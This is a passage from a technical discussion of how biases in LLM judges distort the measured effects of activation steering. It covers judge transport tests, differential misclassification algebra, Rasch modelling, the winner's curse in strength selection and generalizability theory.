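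Some of the drop in accuracy may come from formatting errors, because a response that reached the right option but left out the required answer tag counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues report that missing tags were associated with incoherent text, so this rule affected the steered responses most.

Coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.30 across individual responses. The least coherent responses were right 30–35% of the time, and the most coherent were right 70–90% of the time. Coherence therefore predicts correctness, but only weakly, because a correlation of 0.30 accounts for just 9% of the variation. A judge that relied on coherence would make many halo errors.

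### Stronger effects, larger side effects

The widest survey of these changes is SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026 and used to compare 23 steering methods on Gemma-2. One metric scores how clearly the text expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including lost fluency and relevance, poorer mathematics and general knowledge, and more social bias. The other three measure how well a method carries over to prompts in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

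Yang and colleagues combined the side effects into one score by dividing each change by the range of its metric and averaging the eleven results. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.30 on the 9-billion one, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. If a steering method expressed the concept more than a good prompt did, it also caused more side effects.

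At low strengths, however, some vectors slightly improved the model's MMLU score, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A small rise in accuracy under weak steering can therefore be real, even when the vector has no obvious connection to accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the methods still worked on unfamiliar prompts. They chose each method's strength using English instructions, then gave the steered models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, 13 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, had a clear effect in English. In the other languages, answers lost more relevance than in English under 11 of these methods and more fluency under 9. On the larger model, answers lost more relevance under 14 of 15 methods and more fluency under 10.

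In languages other than English, the target concept often held up better than the rest of the answer. On the smaller model, DiffMean, the usual difference-of-averages method, raised concept expression by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 points out of 2 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages, and it lowered fluency by 0.26 in English and by 0.58 in the others.

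GPT-4o-mini gave all these scores. Yang and colleagues compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, which cancels any constant bias in scoring that language, such as marking all Korean answers lower. But if the judge deducts more for the same damage in Korean than in English, its scoring causes part of the extra loss in Korean.

A truthfulness vector built from questions on one subject might still make the model cautious on another, while its answers drift further off topic. This is an inference from how such vectors behave when the language changes. SteerScope can't test how well a judge would grade such answers, because it scores TruthfulQA from the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed options.

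### Measuring distance from normal output

Researchers often summarise how far steering has moved a model with cross-entropy or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate cross-entropy, they give the steered model a sample of ordinary text and record the probability $p(z_i)$ that it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(z_i)$$

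If steering halves the probability that the model assigns to each actual next token in normal text, cross-entropy rises by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A large rise means that the steered model has become worse at predicting normal text.

KL divergence compares the steered model's next-token probabilities $q$ with the unsteered model's probabilities $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \ln \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

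It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the example about Australia, it is 0.12 at a strength of 1 and 4.2 at a strength of 5.

Neither formula includes the judge's grade or the correct answer. For example, one vector might raise the probability of starting an answer with "Well" from 10% to 50%, and another might do the same for a wrong year. Both would have a KL divergence of 0.51 at that token. The first vector changes no facts, while the second makes errors five times as common, yet a judge with a reference answer might grade both sets of answers without error.

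A small change in the output can also change the judge's grades a lot, as a few added words of doubt did with Llama 3 8B. A high KL divergence is a good reason to check an arm by hand, but the check is still worth doing when the divergence is low.

### Three changes that look alike

When a steered arm gets a different average grade, three things may have happened, separately or together.

- **Accuracy changed.** The steered model gives a larger or smaller share of correct answers.
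- **The text changed.** The answers are longer, more hedged or more repetitive, for example.
- **The judge's errors changed.** Its sensitivity or specificity differs between the arms.

A judge's error rates carry over to steered answers unless steering changes how often the judge misgrades correct or incorrect answers. If the judge grades hedged answers as well as plain ones, a shift toward hedging does not affect those rates. A change in the model's accuracy also does not, by itself, change the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

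A judge that grades unsteered answers accurately may not grade steered answers accurately, even when the questions are the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, stress that a judge's scores can lose their usual meaning even when every prompt is identical, because a different model or setting produces a different kind of response. Steering experiments are designed to change the responses, so a researcher who validated a judge on the unsteered answers to 817 questions has not yet validated it on the steered answers.

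### Testing whether a judge's grades keep their meaning

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for each new condition. Applied to steering, it would have three steps.

1. Collect trusted labels for some unsteered answers, and use them to estimate how likely an answer with each grade is to be correct. This is the calibrated prediction.
2. Collect trusted labels for a random sample of steered answers.
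3. Subtract the calibrated prediction from the trusted label for each of these steered answers, and average the differences.

In symbols, with $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $f(S)$ the calibrated prediction for grade $S$, the test asks whether

$$E_{\text{steered}}[\,Y - f(S)\,] = 0$$

The judge in the first section's table, for instance, passed 128 answers, of which 108 were correct, and failed 72, of which 12 were correct. The calibrated prediction is therefore an 84% probability that a passed answer is correct and a 17% probability that a failed answer is correct. The next table applies these predictions to several possible steered arms.

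| What steering changes | Truly correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge passes | Calibrated prediction | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 60% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 64% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Accuracy only | 80% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 77% | 68.8% | +11.2 |
| Judge accepts more errors | 60% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 74% | 66.8% | −6.8 |
| Judge makes more errors of both kinds | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 64% | 60.0% | 0 |

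The test detects the judge that accepts more errors, but it also shows a gap when only the model's accuracy has changed. The 84% for a pass depends partly on how many unsteered answers were correct, so it is too low when steering makes the model more accurate. Landesberg and Narayan saw this effect when grading pairs of responses. About 51% of the test pairs had a positive label, and when only 30% of the calibration pairs had one, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low. A gap therefore means the calibrated prediction needs refitting, but the judge may not have changed. To find out whether it has, a researcher has to compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity between the arms.

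In the last row, by contrast, the judge has become much less accurate (Youden's J falls from 0.65 to 0.40), but its extra errors cancel, so the mean gap stays at zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the gap separately at different score levels. Here, only 75% of the passed answers are correct instead of the predicted 84%, and 33% of the failed answers are correct instead of the predicted 17%.

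They recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels for each condition. Even if the calibration is exact, the judge in this example has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 50 labels and about 5 with 200. A team with 50 labels would usually miss the 6.8-point gap, so passing the test with a small sample is weak evidence of transport.

Landesberg and Narayan ran the test on responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They fitted the predictions to responses from Llama 3.3 70B, graded by GPT-4.1 nano. The predictions also held for a rerun of the same model, the model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. They failed on deliberately confusing, low-quality responses, whose trusted scores were 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1.

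The trusted scores came from GPT-5, not from people, and measured general quality instead of correctness. The results can't reveal errors that GPT-5 shares with the smaller judge, but they fit the idea that a judge's scores stay reliable across ordinary, well-formed answers and become unreliable when the text breaks down. If the same is true of steered factual answers, mild steering is less likely than strong steering to make the scores unreliable, and checking the judge at one strength is weak evidence that it will be reliable at a higher one.

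### How judges fare on unfamiliar answers

Steered text is especially unfamiliar to judges fine-tuned for one benchmark. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-judge graded answers well when they came from UnifiedQA, a model family left out of its training data, but did much less well on long-form answers from GPT-3. The form of an answer may therefore affect a judge's accuracy more than which model wrote it. If so, steering could make grading much less accurate when it produces long or muddled answers, but should have little effect if answers stay short and intact.

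Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied this kind of judge more systematically. They trained nine judges, using three training methods on each of three models, to pick the one correct answer in each pair. The training pairs came from older, weaker models, and the test included pairs from newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers.

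Singh and colleagues also checked whether the newer answers were harder to grade, since a strong model's mistakes can look more plausible. They retrained the judges on answers from the stronger models and repeated the test. Every judge improved, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The test answers were the same, so that part of the loss came from unfamiliarity, not difficulty. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in training, so GPT-judge's success with UnifiedQA's answers to familiar questions may overstate how well it would do on new questions.

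Xenos et al. and Skifstad et al. graded steered answers with fine-tuned judges of this general kind, so the finding that unfamiliar text lowers accuracy plausibly applies to their judges. The size of the loss does not apply to them, because choosing between two mathematical solutions is a different task from checking a single factual answer. Including some steered answers in a judge's training data would probably help it grade steered text, though nobody appears to have tried this.

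A correction fitted to a prompted judge's scores may not carry over to new kinds of answer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, using answers from eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, general knowledge and computer code. They then fitted a correction to a judge's probabilities on one task and applied it to another, making 1,176 transfers in total.

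In the main set of 448 transfers, a common correction called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse 34% of the time when fitted to the old task and 12% of the time when fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new one. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction that only makes the probabilities more or less extreme, made them worse 13% of the time when fitted to the old task and 9% when fitted to the new one.

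These tasks differ from each other far more than two arms that answer the same questions do, and most of the judges were small, so 34% is probably too pessimistic an estimate for a steering study. The benefit of fresh labels is more likely to carry over to steering studies, because it doesn't depend on why the old correction failed. It also held when Afrin and Shihab repeated the experiment with answers from a second model.

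Their explanation of why accuracy is a poor warning sign is mathematical, so it applies to steering unchanged. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%, and these probabilities are right for the unsteered arm. In the steered arm, the judge gives the same scores, but the answers scored 25% are now correct 75% of the time, and those scored 75% are correct 25% of the time. Both arms are 50% correct and have the same average score, but the judge's probabilities are badly wrong for the steered arm. A steered arm may therefore need a new calibration even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

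Judges of whether a response is harmful provide a more extreme example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on outputs that differed in style and content from those used to validate them, and found that their accuracy fell close to chance. This is a reason to distrust validation on ordinary text when a judge will grade steered answers. It does not show how often a judge would misgrade a steered model's factual answers, because the sample contained only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged, which overrepresented hard cases, and because judging harm differs from checking a fact such as a date.

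Afrin and Shihab prove that, without new labels, no method is guaranteed to detect such failures from the steered answers and their grades unless it makes further assumptions about those answers. Suppose every steered answer receives the same score, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The texts and grades look the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate of the share correct, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

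## What happens to a measured steering effect when the judge errs more in one arm?

If steering changes how often a judge misgrades answers, the measured effect will be wrong by an amount that can be calculated with simple algebra. A difference of a few percentage points in sensitivity or specificity between arms is enough to create an apparent gain, hide a real one or reverse the effect's direction.

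### From true accuracy to judged accuracy

A judge passes most correct answers and, by mistake, some incorrect ones. If a share $p$ of an arm's answers is truly correct, the share that the judge passes is

$$r = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. Rearranging gives $r = (1 - Sp) + Jp$, so each extra point of true accuracy adds $J$ points to judged accuracy. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, the constant cancels when we subtract one arm from the other:

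$$r_1 - r_0 = J\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here 1 marks the steered arm and 0 the unsteered one. If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, a judge with a $J$ of 0.65 would report a true gain of 10 points as 6.5. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a study of when a company can release a change to an AI product based on automated grading, treats equal error rates as the benign case. The measured effect shrinks but keeps the right direction as long as the judge is better than chance.

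To handle unequal error rates, it helps to write out the judge's net leniency, which is its pass rate minus the true share of correct answers:

$$b = (1 - Sp)(1 - p) - (1 - Se)\,p$$

The first term is the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. Net leniency depends on the answers as well as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge's errors cancel only when the model is right 75% of the time. It would report an accuracy of 60% for a model that is right half the time, and 84% for a model that is right 90% of the time.

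The measured effect differs from the true one by the difference in net leniency between the arms:

$$(r_1 - r_0) - (p_1 - p_0) = b_1 - b_0$$

Epidemiologists have long used the same algebra when a medical test is less accurate in one group of patients than in another, a problem they call differential misclassification.

### A false gain of 7.5 points

Suppose steering makes wrong answers more convincing without changing accuracy. The judge passes 95% of correct answers in both arms, but its specificity falls from 90% in the unsteered arm to 75% in the steered arm.

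| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Correct and passed | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Incorrect but passed | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Judged accuracy | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Net leniency (points) | +2.5 | +10.0 |

The judge's grades show a gain of 7.5 points when the true gain is zero. With 817 answers in each arm, a standard significance test would give a p-value of about 0.002. Grading ten times as many answers would lower the p-value further but would not remove the false gain.

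As in the earlier example of pooled arms, overall agreement would not suggest a problem. It is 88.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which is commonly classed as substantial.

### A real gain that disappears

Suppose steering raises true accuracy from 50% to 60% but also makes the model hedge. Specificity stays at 90%, while sensitivity falls from 95% to 80% because the judge rejects some correct answers for sounding unsure. Judged accuracy then falls from 52.5% to 52.0%, so a ten-point improvement appears as a half-point loss. A 15-point drop in sensitivity is plausible, given that Llama 3 8B lost 47 points in the hedging experiment described earlier when phrases of doubt were added to the same answers.

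Much smaller differences in the judge's error rates between arms can reverse a small effect. In an example from Schultzberg, a change to a product raises true accuracy from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 95% for both versions, but its sensitivity is 90% for the old outputs and 87% for the new ones. As a result, measured accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points.

Schultzberg separates the shrinking of the true effect from the bias that unequal errors add:

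$$r_1 - r_0 = J_0\,(p_1 - p_0) + (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1 - p_1)$$

The sum of the last two terms is a weighted average of the loss in specificity and the gain in sensitivity, so it can't exceed the larger of the two changes. If neither rate differs between the arms by more than 3 points, a judged gain of 10 points can't be entirely false. But showing that the rates are so close takes a lot of labelling. When specificity is about 90%, a team would need around 770 incorrect answers from each arm to measure the difference in specificity to within 3 points.

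### How a blind judge can still favour an arm

Researchers often hide the arm from the judge. This prevents it from favouring steered answers because of their label, but doesn't make its error rates equal in both arms. The judge still reads the text, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, and its errors can depend on features that are more common in one arm.

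Suppose a judge rejects 95% of short wrong answers but only 55% of long ones, whichever arm they come from. If one in eight of the unsteered model's wrong answers is long, the judge's specificity in that arm is 90%. If half of the steered model's wrong answers are long, its specificity there is 75%. These are the rates that produced the false gain of 7.5 points, even though the judge treats any given answer the same way in both arms.

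Features such as length can have a large effect on a judge's accuracy. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that graded recordings of AI agents using websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the recordings, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, because longer tasks also differ in other ways. Judging an agent's work is also harder than checking a short factual answer.

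A team could try to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of answer, but this quickly requires many labels. When Ameur and colleagues simulated a division into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of actions, 600 labelled examples adequately covered only 21% of the material to be graded, on average. Even 4,800 examples covered only about 80%. Labelling a random sample from each arm is simpler because the team doesn't have to know in advance which features mislead the judge.

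### Six prompts and one scorer

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, October 2026) is the closest published measurement of this problem. Crayton asked six language models 180 questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, using six kinds of prompt. One asked the model to reconsider its answer, and another insisted that the thing was real and demanded an answer without hedging. The prompts serve as the arms, and Crayton did not alter the models' activations.

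An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. It applied written rules to clear cases and sent ambiguous ones to the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A false positive here is an acceptable response that the scorer marked as making an unsupported claim. The reference labels came from another model, Mistral Large 3.

On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92.4% of the time. It found 120 of the 124 unsupported claims and raised 18 false alarms. Its F1 score, a common summary of how well a scorer finds positive cases, was

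$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 120}{2 \times 120 + 18 + 4} = 0.916$$

Most researchers would accept a scorer with these results. The figures for individual prompts were much less even.

| Prompt | Unsupported claims among 48 responses | False-positive rate | Excess of positive verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 33.3% (7 of 21) | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 10 | 2.6% (1 of 38) | −4.2 |
| Neutral | 23 | 4.0% (1 of 25) | +2.1 |
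| Existence | 16 | 9.4% (3 of 32) | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 17.9% (5 of 28) | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 5.0% (1 of 20) | +2.1 |

The last column is the scorer's rate of positive verdicts minus the reference rater's. The difference between two rows in that column is the scorer's error when comparing those two prompts. In this sample, the scorer would overstate the difference between Confidence and Neutral by about 8 points.

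Each false-positive rate comes from only 20 to 38 responses, and a test of whether the rates were all equal gave a p-value of 0.105. The audit therefore doesn't prove that the scorer treated the prompts differently, but it does show that large differences are possible even with an F1 of 0.916. Crayton estimates that detecting a ten-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 acceptable responses to each.

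A second audit tested the comparisons directly. For each of 300 question-model pairs, it collected one response to each of four follow-up prompts. Two models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, independently labelled all 1,200 responses. The table shows differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the main reference rater.

| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral Large 3 | MiniMax M3 |
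|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus an order to assume existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The Certainty-only prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge without insisting that the thing in question existed. It raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scores, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, an increase not clearly different from zero. The automatic scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The other two effects kept their direction under the reference labels, and one hardly changed in size, so the scorer was adequate for one conclusion even though it was misleading about the Certainty-only prompt.

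Crayton also tried to correct the difference between Confidence and Neutral, using the scorer's error rates from the balanced sample. The estimate fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, the error rates were too uncertain for the correction to be useful.

The audit's results also depended on how it chose its responses. On a separate sample of 550 responses that deliberately included many hard cases, the scorer's F1 was only 0.669. The Authority prompt produced 25 points more unsupported claims than the Existence prompt in the balanced data but 5 points fewer in the hard sample, even by the reference labels. A steering team that checks only the answers on which two judges disagree could be misled in the same way, since those answers are useful for finding mistakes but give a poor estimate of how common mistakes are.

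Even perfect labels could not make the comparison between Authority and Existence valid, because the Existence prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically, so an invented detail about an imaginary film might be what the user asked for. A steering vector that pushes a model towards fiction could cause the same problem.

The reference raters were language models, and no person labelled any responses. The two raters disagreed on 4.75% of labels, and changing seven of the 600 labels would erase the remaining 2.3 points. The raters may also share errors with each other or with the automatic scorer. The study shows that the bias can be large enough to matter when only the prompt changes, but not how large it is when steering produces repetitive or broken text.

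### Substantial agreement and a false finding

In a test with human reference scores, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six language models on 860 essays by US students learning English. The essays covered four topics, which here stand in for the arms of a steering study. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the six-model panel agreed substantially with trained human raters (weighted kappa = 0.66).

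The panel's scores differed significantly between essay topics ($p = 0.0002$), but the human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not ($p = 0.47$). The panel overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. These biases are too small to lower the agreement much, but large enough to produce a statistically significant but false finding.

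Arawjo also constructed the opposite case with synthetic data. New writing instructions improve the feedback's true quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter, and the judge favors longer feedback. The judge scores the new feedback 0.08 points lower than the old, although its agreement with the human labels is 0.83.

Requiring higher agreement doesn't solve the problem of unequal errors between arms. In simulations of pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappas reduced the risk of a false finding, but in one setting a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time. The biases may be smaller when judges grade facts, but the comparison of two averages is just as vulnerable to them.

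### Adding the arm to the Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model ordinarily gives each judge one severity for all answers. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that this may be unrealistic when a rater's bias varies with whom the rater is assessing. A steering team can relax the assumption with an extra term for each combination of judge and arm:

$$\ln \frac{P_{nja}}{1 - P_{nja}} = q_n - s_j - u_{ja}$$

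The term $u_{ja}$ is judge $j$'s additional severity towards arm $a$. A positive value for the steered arm means the judge is stricter towards steered answers than its general severity would predict, and a negative value means it is more lenient. This is differential rater functioning expressed in logits.

Suppose again that correct answers have a quality of 2 and incorrect ones −2, and that half the answers in each arm are correct. A judge with a severity of 0 passes 50% of the unsteered answers. If it is one logit more lenient towards steered answers, it passes 61% of them.

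A single term per arm assumes that the judge's leniency changes equally for correct and incorrect answers. In the 7.5-point false gain example, the judge became 1.1 logits more lenient towards incorrect answers and no more lenient towards correct ones. A single term would average these two changes and fit neither well. With trusted labels, a researcher can fit separate terms for correct and incorrect answers, which amounts to estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm.

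Sachdeva and Boudol used such terms for the nine language models that rated hate speech. They ran three tests for departures from a scale anchored to human ratings.

| What varied | Terms or models tested | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Survey item | 90 combinations of model and item | 30 |
| Order of the questions | 9 models | 4 |
| Group that the comment was about | 126 combinations of model and group | 82 |

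In the test of survey items, chance alone would produce about nine significant terms at the loosest threshold. All nine models were more likely than expected to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A single severity estimate per model would average out these opposite errors.

The test of question order is the easiest to adapt to steering. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated each model's severity with the survey questions in their original order and again in reverse. With the order reversed, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by almost half. A steering team could similarly estimate a judge's severity separately for unsteered and steered answers, provided it had trusted labels for the quality of the answers.

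Whether a text is hate speech is much more a matter of opinion than whether an answer about a date is correct, so these counts are poor evidence of how often judges of factual correctness would fail.

### Why a shared shift needs an anchor

All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than comparable comments about other groups. Sachdeva and Boudol could detect this because the comments' scores came from human ratings. If they had estimated the scores from the models' ratings alone, the part of the shift in ratings that all nine models shared would have made the comments about Muslims look more hateful.

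In a steering experiment, every judge can be more lenient towards steered answers. If $T$ is the average change in answer quality that steering causes and $c$ is this extra leniency, the log-odds of a pass rise by $T + c$, and we cannot tell from the verdicts how much of that sum is due to each.

| Possible explanation | True change in quality, $T$ | Shared leniency, $c$ | Change in log-odds of a pass |
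|---|---|---|---|
| Steering improves the answers | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Steering has no effect on quality | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Steering makes the answers worse | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

Suppose three judges are more lenient towards steered answers by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 logits. Fitting a Rasch model without trusted labels requires fixing their average shift, usually at zero. The first judge would then appear 0.3 logits too strict towards steered answers, the second neutral, and the third 0.3 logits too lenient, while the estimated steering effect would be 0.7 logits too high.

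Ameur and colleagues reach the same limit with a different statistical method. If three judges are all better than chance and make independent errors on answers of the same kind and correctness, one can work out each judge's error rates from their pattern of agreement, without any trusted labels. This no longer works if the judges share errors, and their verdicts can't be used to estimate how much they share. In a simulation, the label-free method's average error grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges shared more errors. Having people check a random 10% of the cases kept the error at or below 1 point.

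Anchors, which are answers from both arms whose correctness someone has established independently of the judges, can show whether the judges' standard differs between the arms. It does if they pass correct steered answers more often than correct unsteered ones, or incorrect steered answers more often than incorrect unsteered ones. Answers that steering left unchanged can't serve as anchors, because a judge that sees only the text will treat identical answers alike. They would show no difference even if the judge misgraded every answer that steering had altered.

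### Choosing the steering strength by judge score

So far the steering strength has been fixed, but researchers usually try many settings and keep the one with the best judge score. Hundia and colleagues steered models towards behaviours such as corrigibility in free text. Their full search covered 110 settings (22 layers at five strengths), with 32 test prompts for each behaviour. They chose the setting using GPT-4o-mini's scores, then had the same model grade the test responses. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used an automatic optimiser to search for settings based on a judge's scores, averaged over 100 questions. The study also included manual spot-checks of several hundred scored responses.

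The highest score tends to fall on a setting at which errors raised it, a problem that statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement, which for gains with normally distributed errors is

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains across $K$ settings and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

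Suppose true gains and measurement errors both vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then $\sigma$ is 4.2 and $h^2$ is 0.5. On average, the best of 10 settings will look 3.3 points better than it is, and the best of 100 will look 5.3 points better. Neighbouring layers and strengths produce similar answers, so 110 settings behave like fewer independent ones.

Selective reporting can mislead even when a team tests only one setting. Suppose steering truly lowers accuracy by 1 point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team reports the result only when the measured effect is positive, the reported gain will average about half a point.

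Part of the error comes from the particular questions used to select settings, and testing on new questions removes it. Hundia and colleagues chose settings on one set of prompts and reported results on another for this reason. Judge bias, however, remains on new questions. If a judge is too lenient towards confident errors, and a steering strength of 3 produces many of them, the judge will be too lenient at that strength on any similar set of questions.

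This invented example leaves out chance variation, so every false difference comes from the judge.

| Strength | Truly correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 58.5% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 63.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 62.5% |

A team that trusts the judge will choose a strength of 3 and report a gain of 10.6 points. The true gain at that strength is 4 points, and a strength of 2 would have given 8 points. At a strength of 4, the model is less accurate than it was without steering, but its judged accuracy is almost the highest in the table.

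Selecting candidates by their judge scores can exploit a judge's weaknesses, although the evidence for this comes from programming rather than steering. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), keeping the candidates with the best scores was enough to exploit the judge on a coding task in both runs. Making the judge commit to its own answer first prevented this. But on a task the judge could not solve, the same remedy made the outcome worse, and in one run the final candidates were exactly as correct as the judge's own answer. A judge that grades without a reference answer might similarly give the highest scores to the steering strength at which the model best reproduces the judge's misconceptions.

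A trusted check can expose the problem if it uses new questions and covers the strength selected using the judge's scores. In the example above, a team would select a strength of 3, then have people label random answers from that arm and the unsteered arm without seeing which arm each answer came from or the judge's verdict. The true difference in the judge's net leniency between the two arms is 6.6 points. With 400 labels per arm, the margin of error on that difference would be 4.7 points, so the check would usually detect the inflated gain. With 100 labels per arm, the margin would be 9.5 points and the check would probably miss it.

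The labels must stay separate from any tuning. Arawjo warns that a judge adjusted to match the labelled answers, even by informal changes to its prompt, will seem more accurate than it is. Tuning the steering strength against the labels causes the same problem. If the team switches from a strength of 3 to 2 because of the check, the labels have helped choose the strength, and the team needs new ones to measure the gain at the final strength.

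## How many judges, prompts and repeated gradings are enough?

A team that grades its answers with one judge and one prompt might have estimated a different steering effect with another reasonable judge or another wording of the same instructions. The usual standard error doesn't include this variation because it reflects only the choice of questions. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much the judge, prompt and questions each contribute to variation in the estimate, and to predict how much more precise the estimate would be with more judges or prompts.

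### Splitting the error into its sources

Classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory splits it among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains.

1. Choose the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In an exam, this is the candidates.
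2. List the facets, which are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge, the prompt and the particular run.
3. Collect scores under every combination of these conditions, and estimate how much variance each facet and each combination adds. This is the generalizability study, or G-study.
4. Use those variances to predict the reliability of other designs without running them. This is the decision study, or D-study.

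Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through the steps with simulated data. Three models score 120 short texts by learners of English on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model grades every text five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 scores. The G-study gives these variances.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.089 | Some texts score higher under all conditions |
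| Model | 0.077 | Some models are stricter on every text |
| Wording | 0.053 | Some wordings make scores lower on every text |
| Model × wording | 0.009 | A wording's strictness depends on the model |
| Text × model | 0.154 | Models rank the texts differently |
| Text × wording | 0.052 | Wordings rank the texts differently |
| Text × model × wording | 0.072 | The ranking depends on the particular pairing |
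| Repeated grading and remainder | 0.108 | Scores change from run to run |

The last four sources can change which text scores higher, so they make up the relative error. With $n_m$ models, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ gradings for each pairing, its variance is

$$\frac{0.154}{n_m} + \frac{0.052}{n_w} + \frac{0.072}{n_m n_w} + \frac{0.108}{n_m n_w n_r}$$

For a single grading, the variance from the texts is 1.089 and the variance from other sources is 0.386. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance that comes from the texts, is therefore 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74.

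A strict judge model or prompt wording shifts every score without changing the order. Absolute error includes these shifts, which add 0.139 for a single grading and reduce the coefficient to 0.67. A researcher who only wants to rank texts can use the coefficient that excludes these shifts, but one who reports a level, such as the percentage of answers that are correct, needs the lower one.

The D-study puts other numbers into the same formula.

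| Models | Wordings | Gradings per pairing | Total gradings per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

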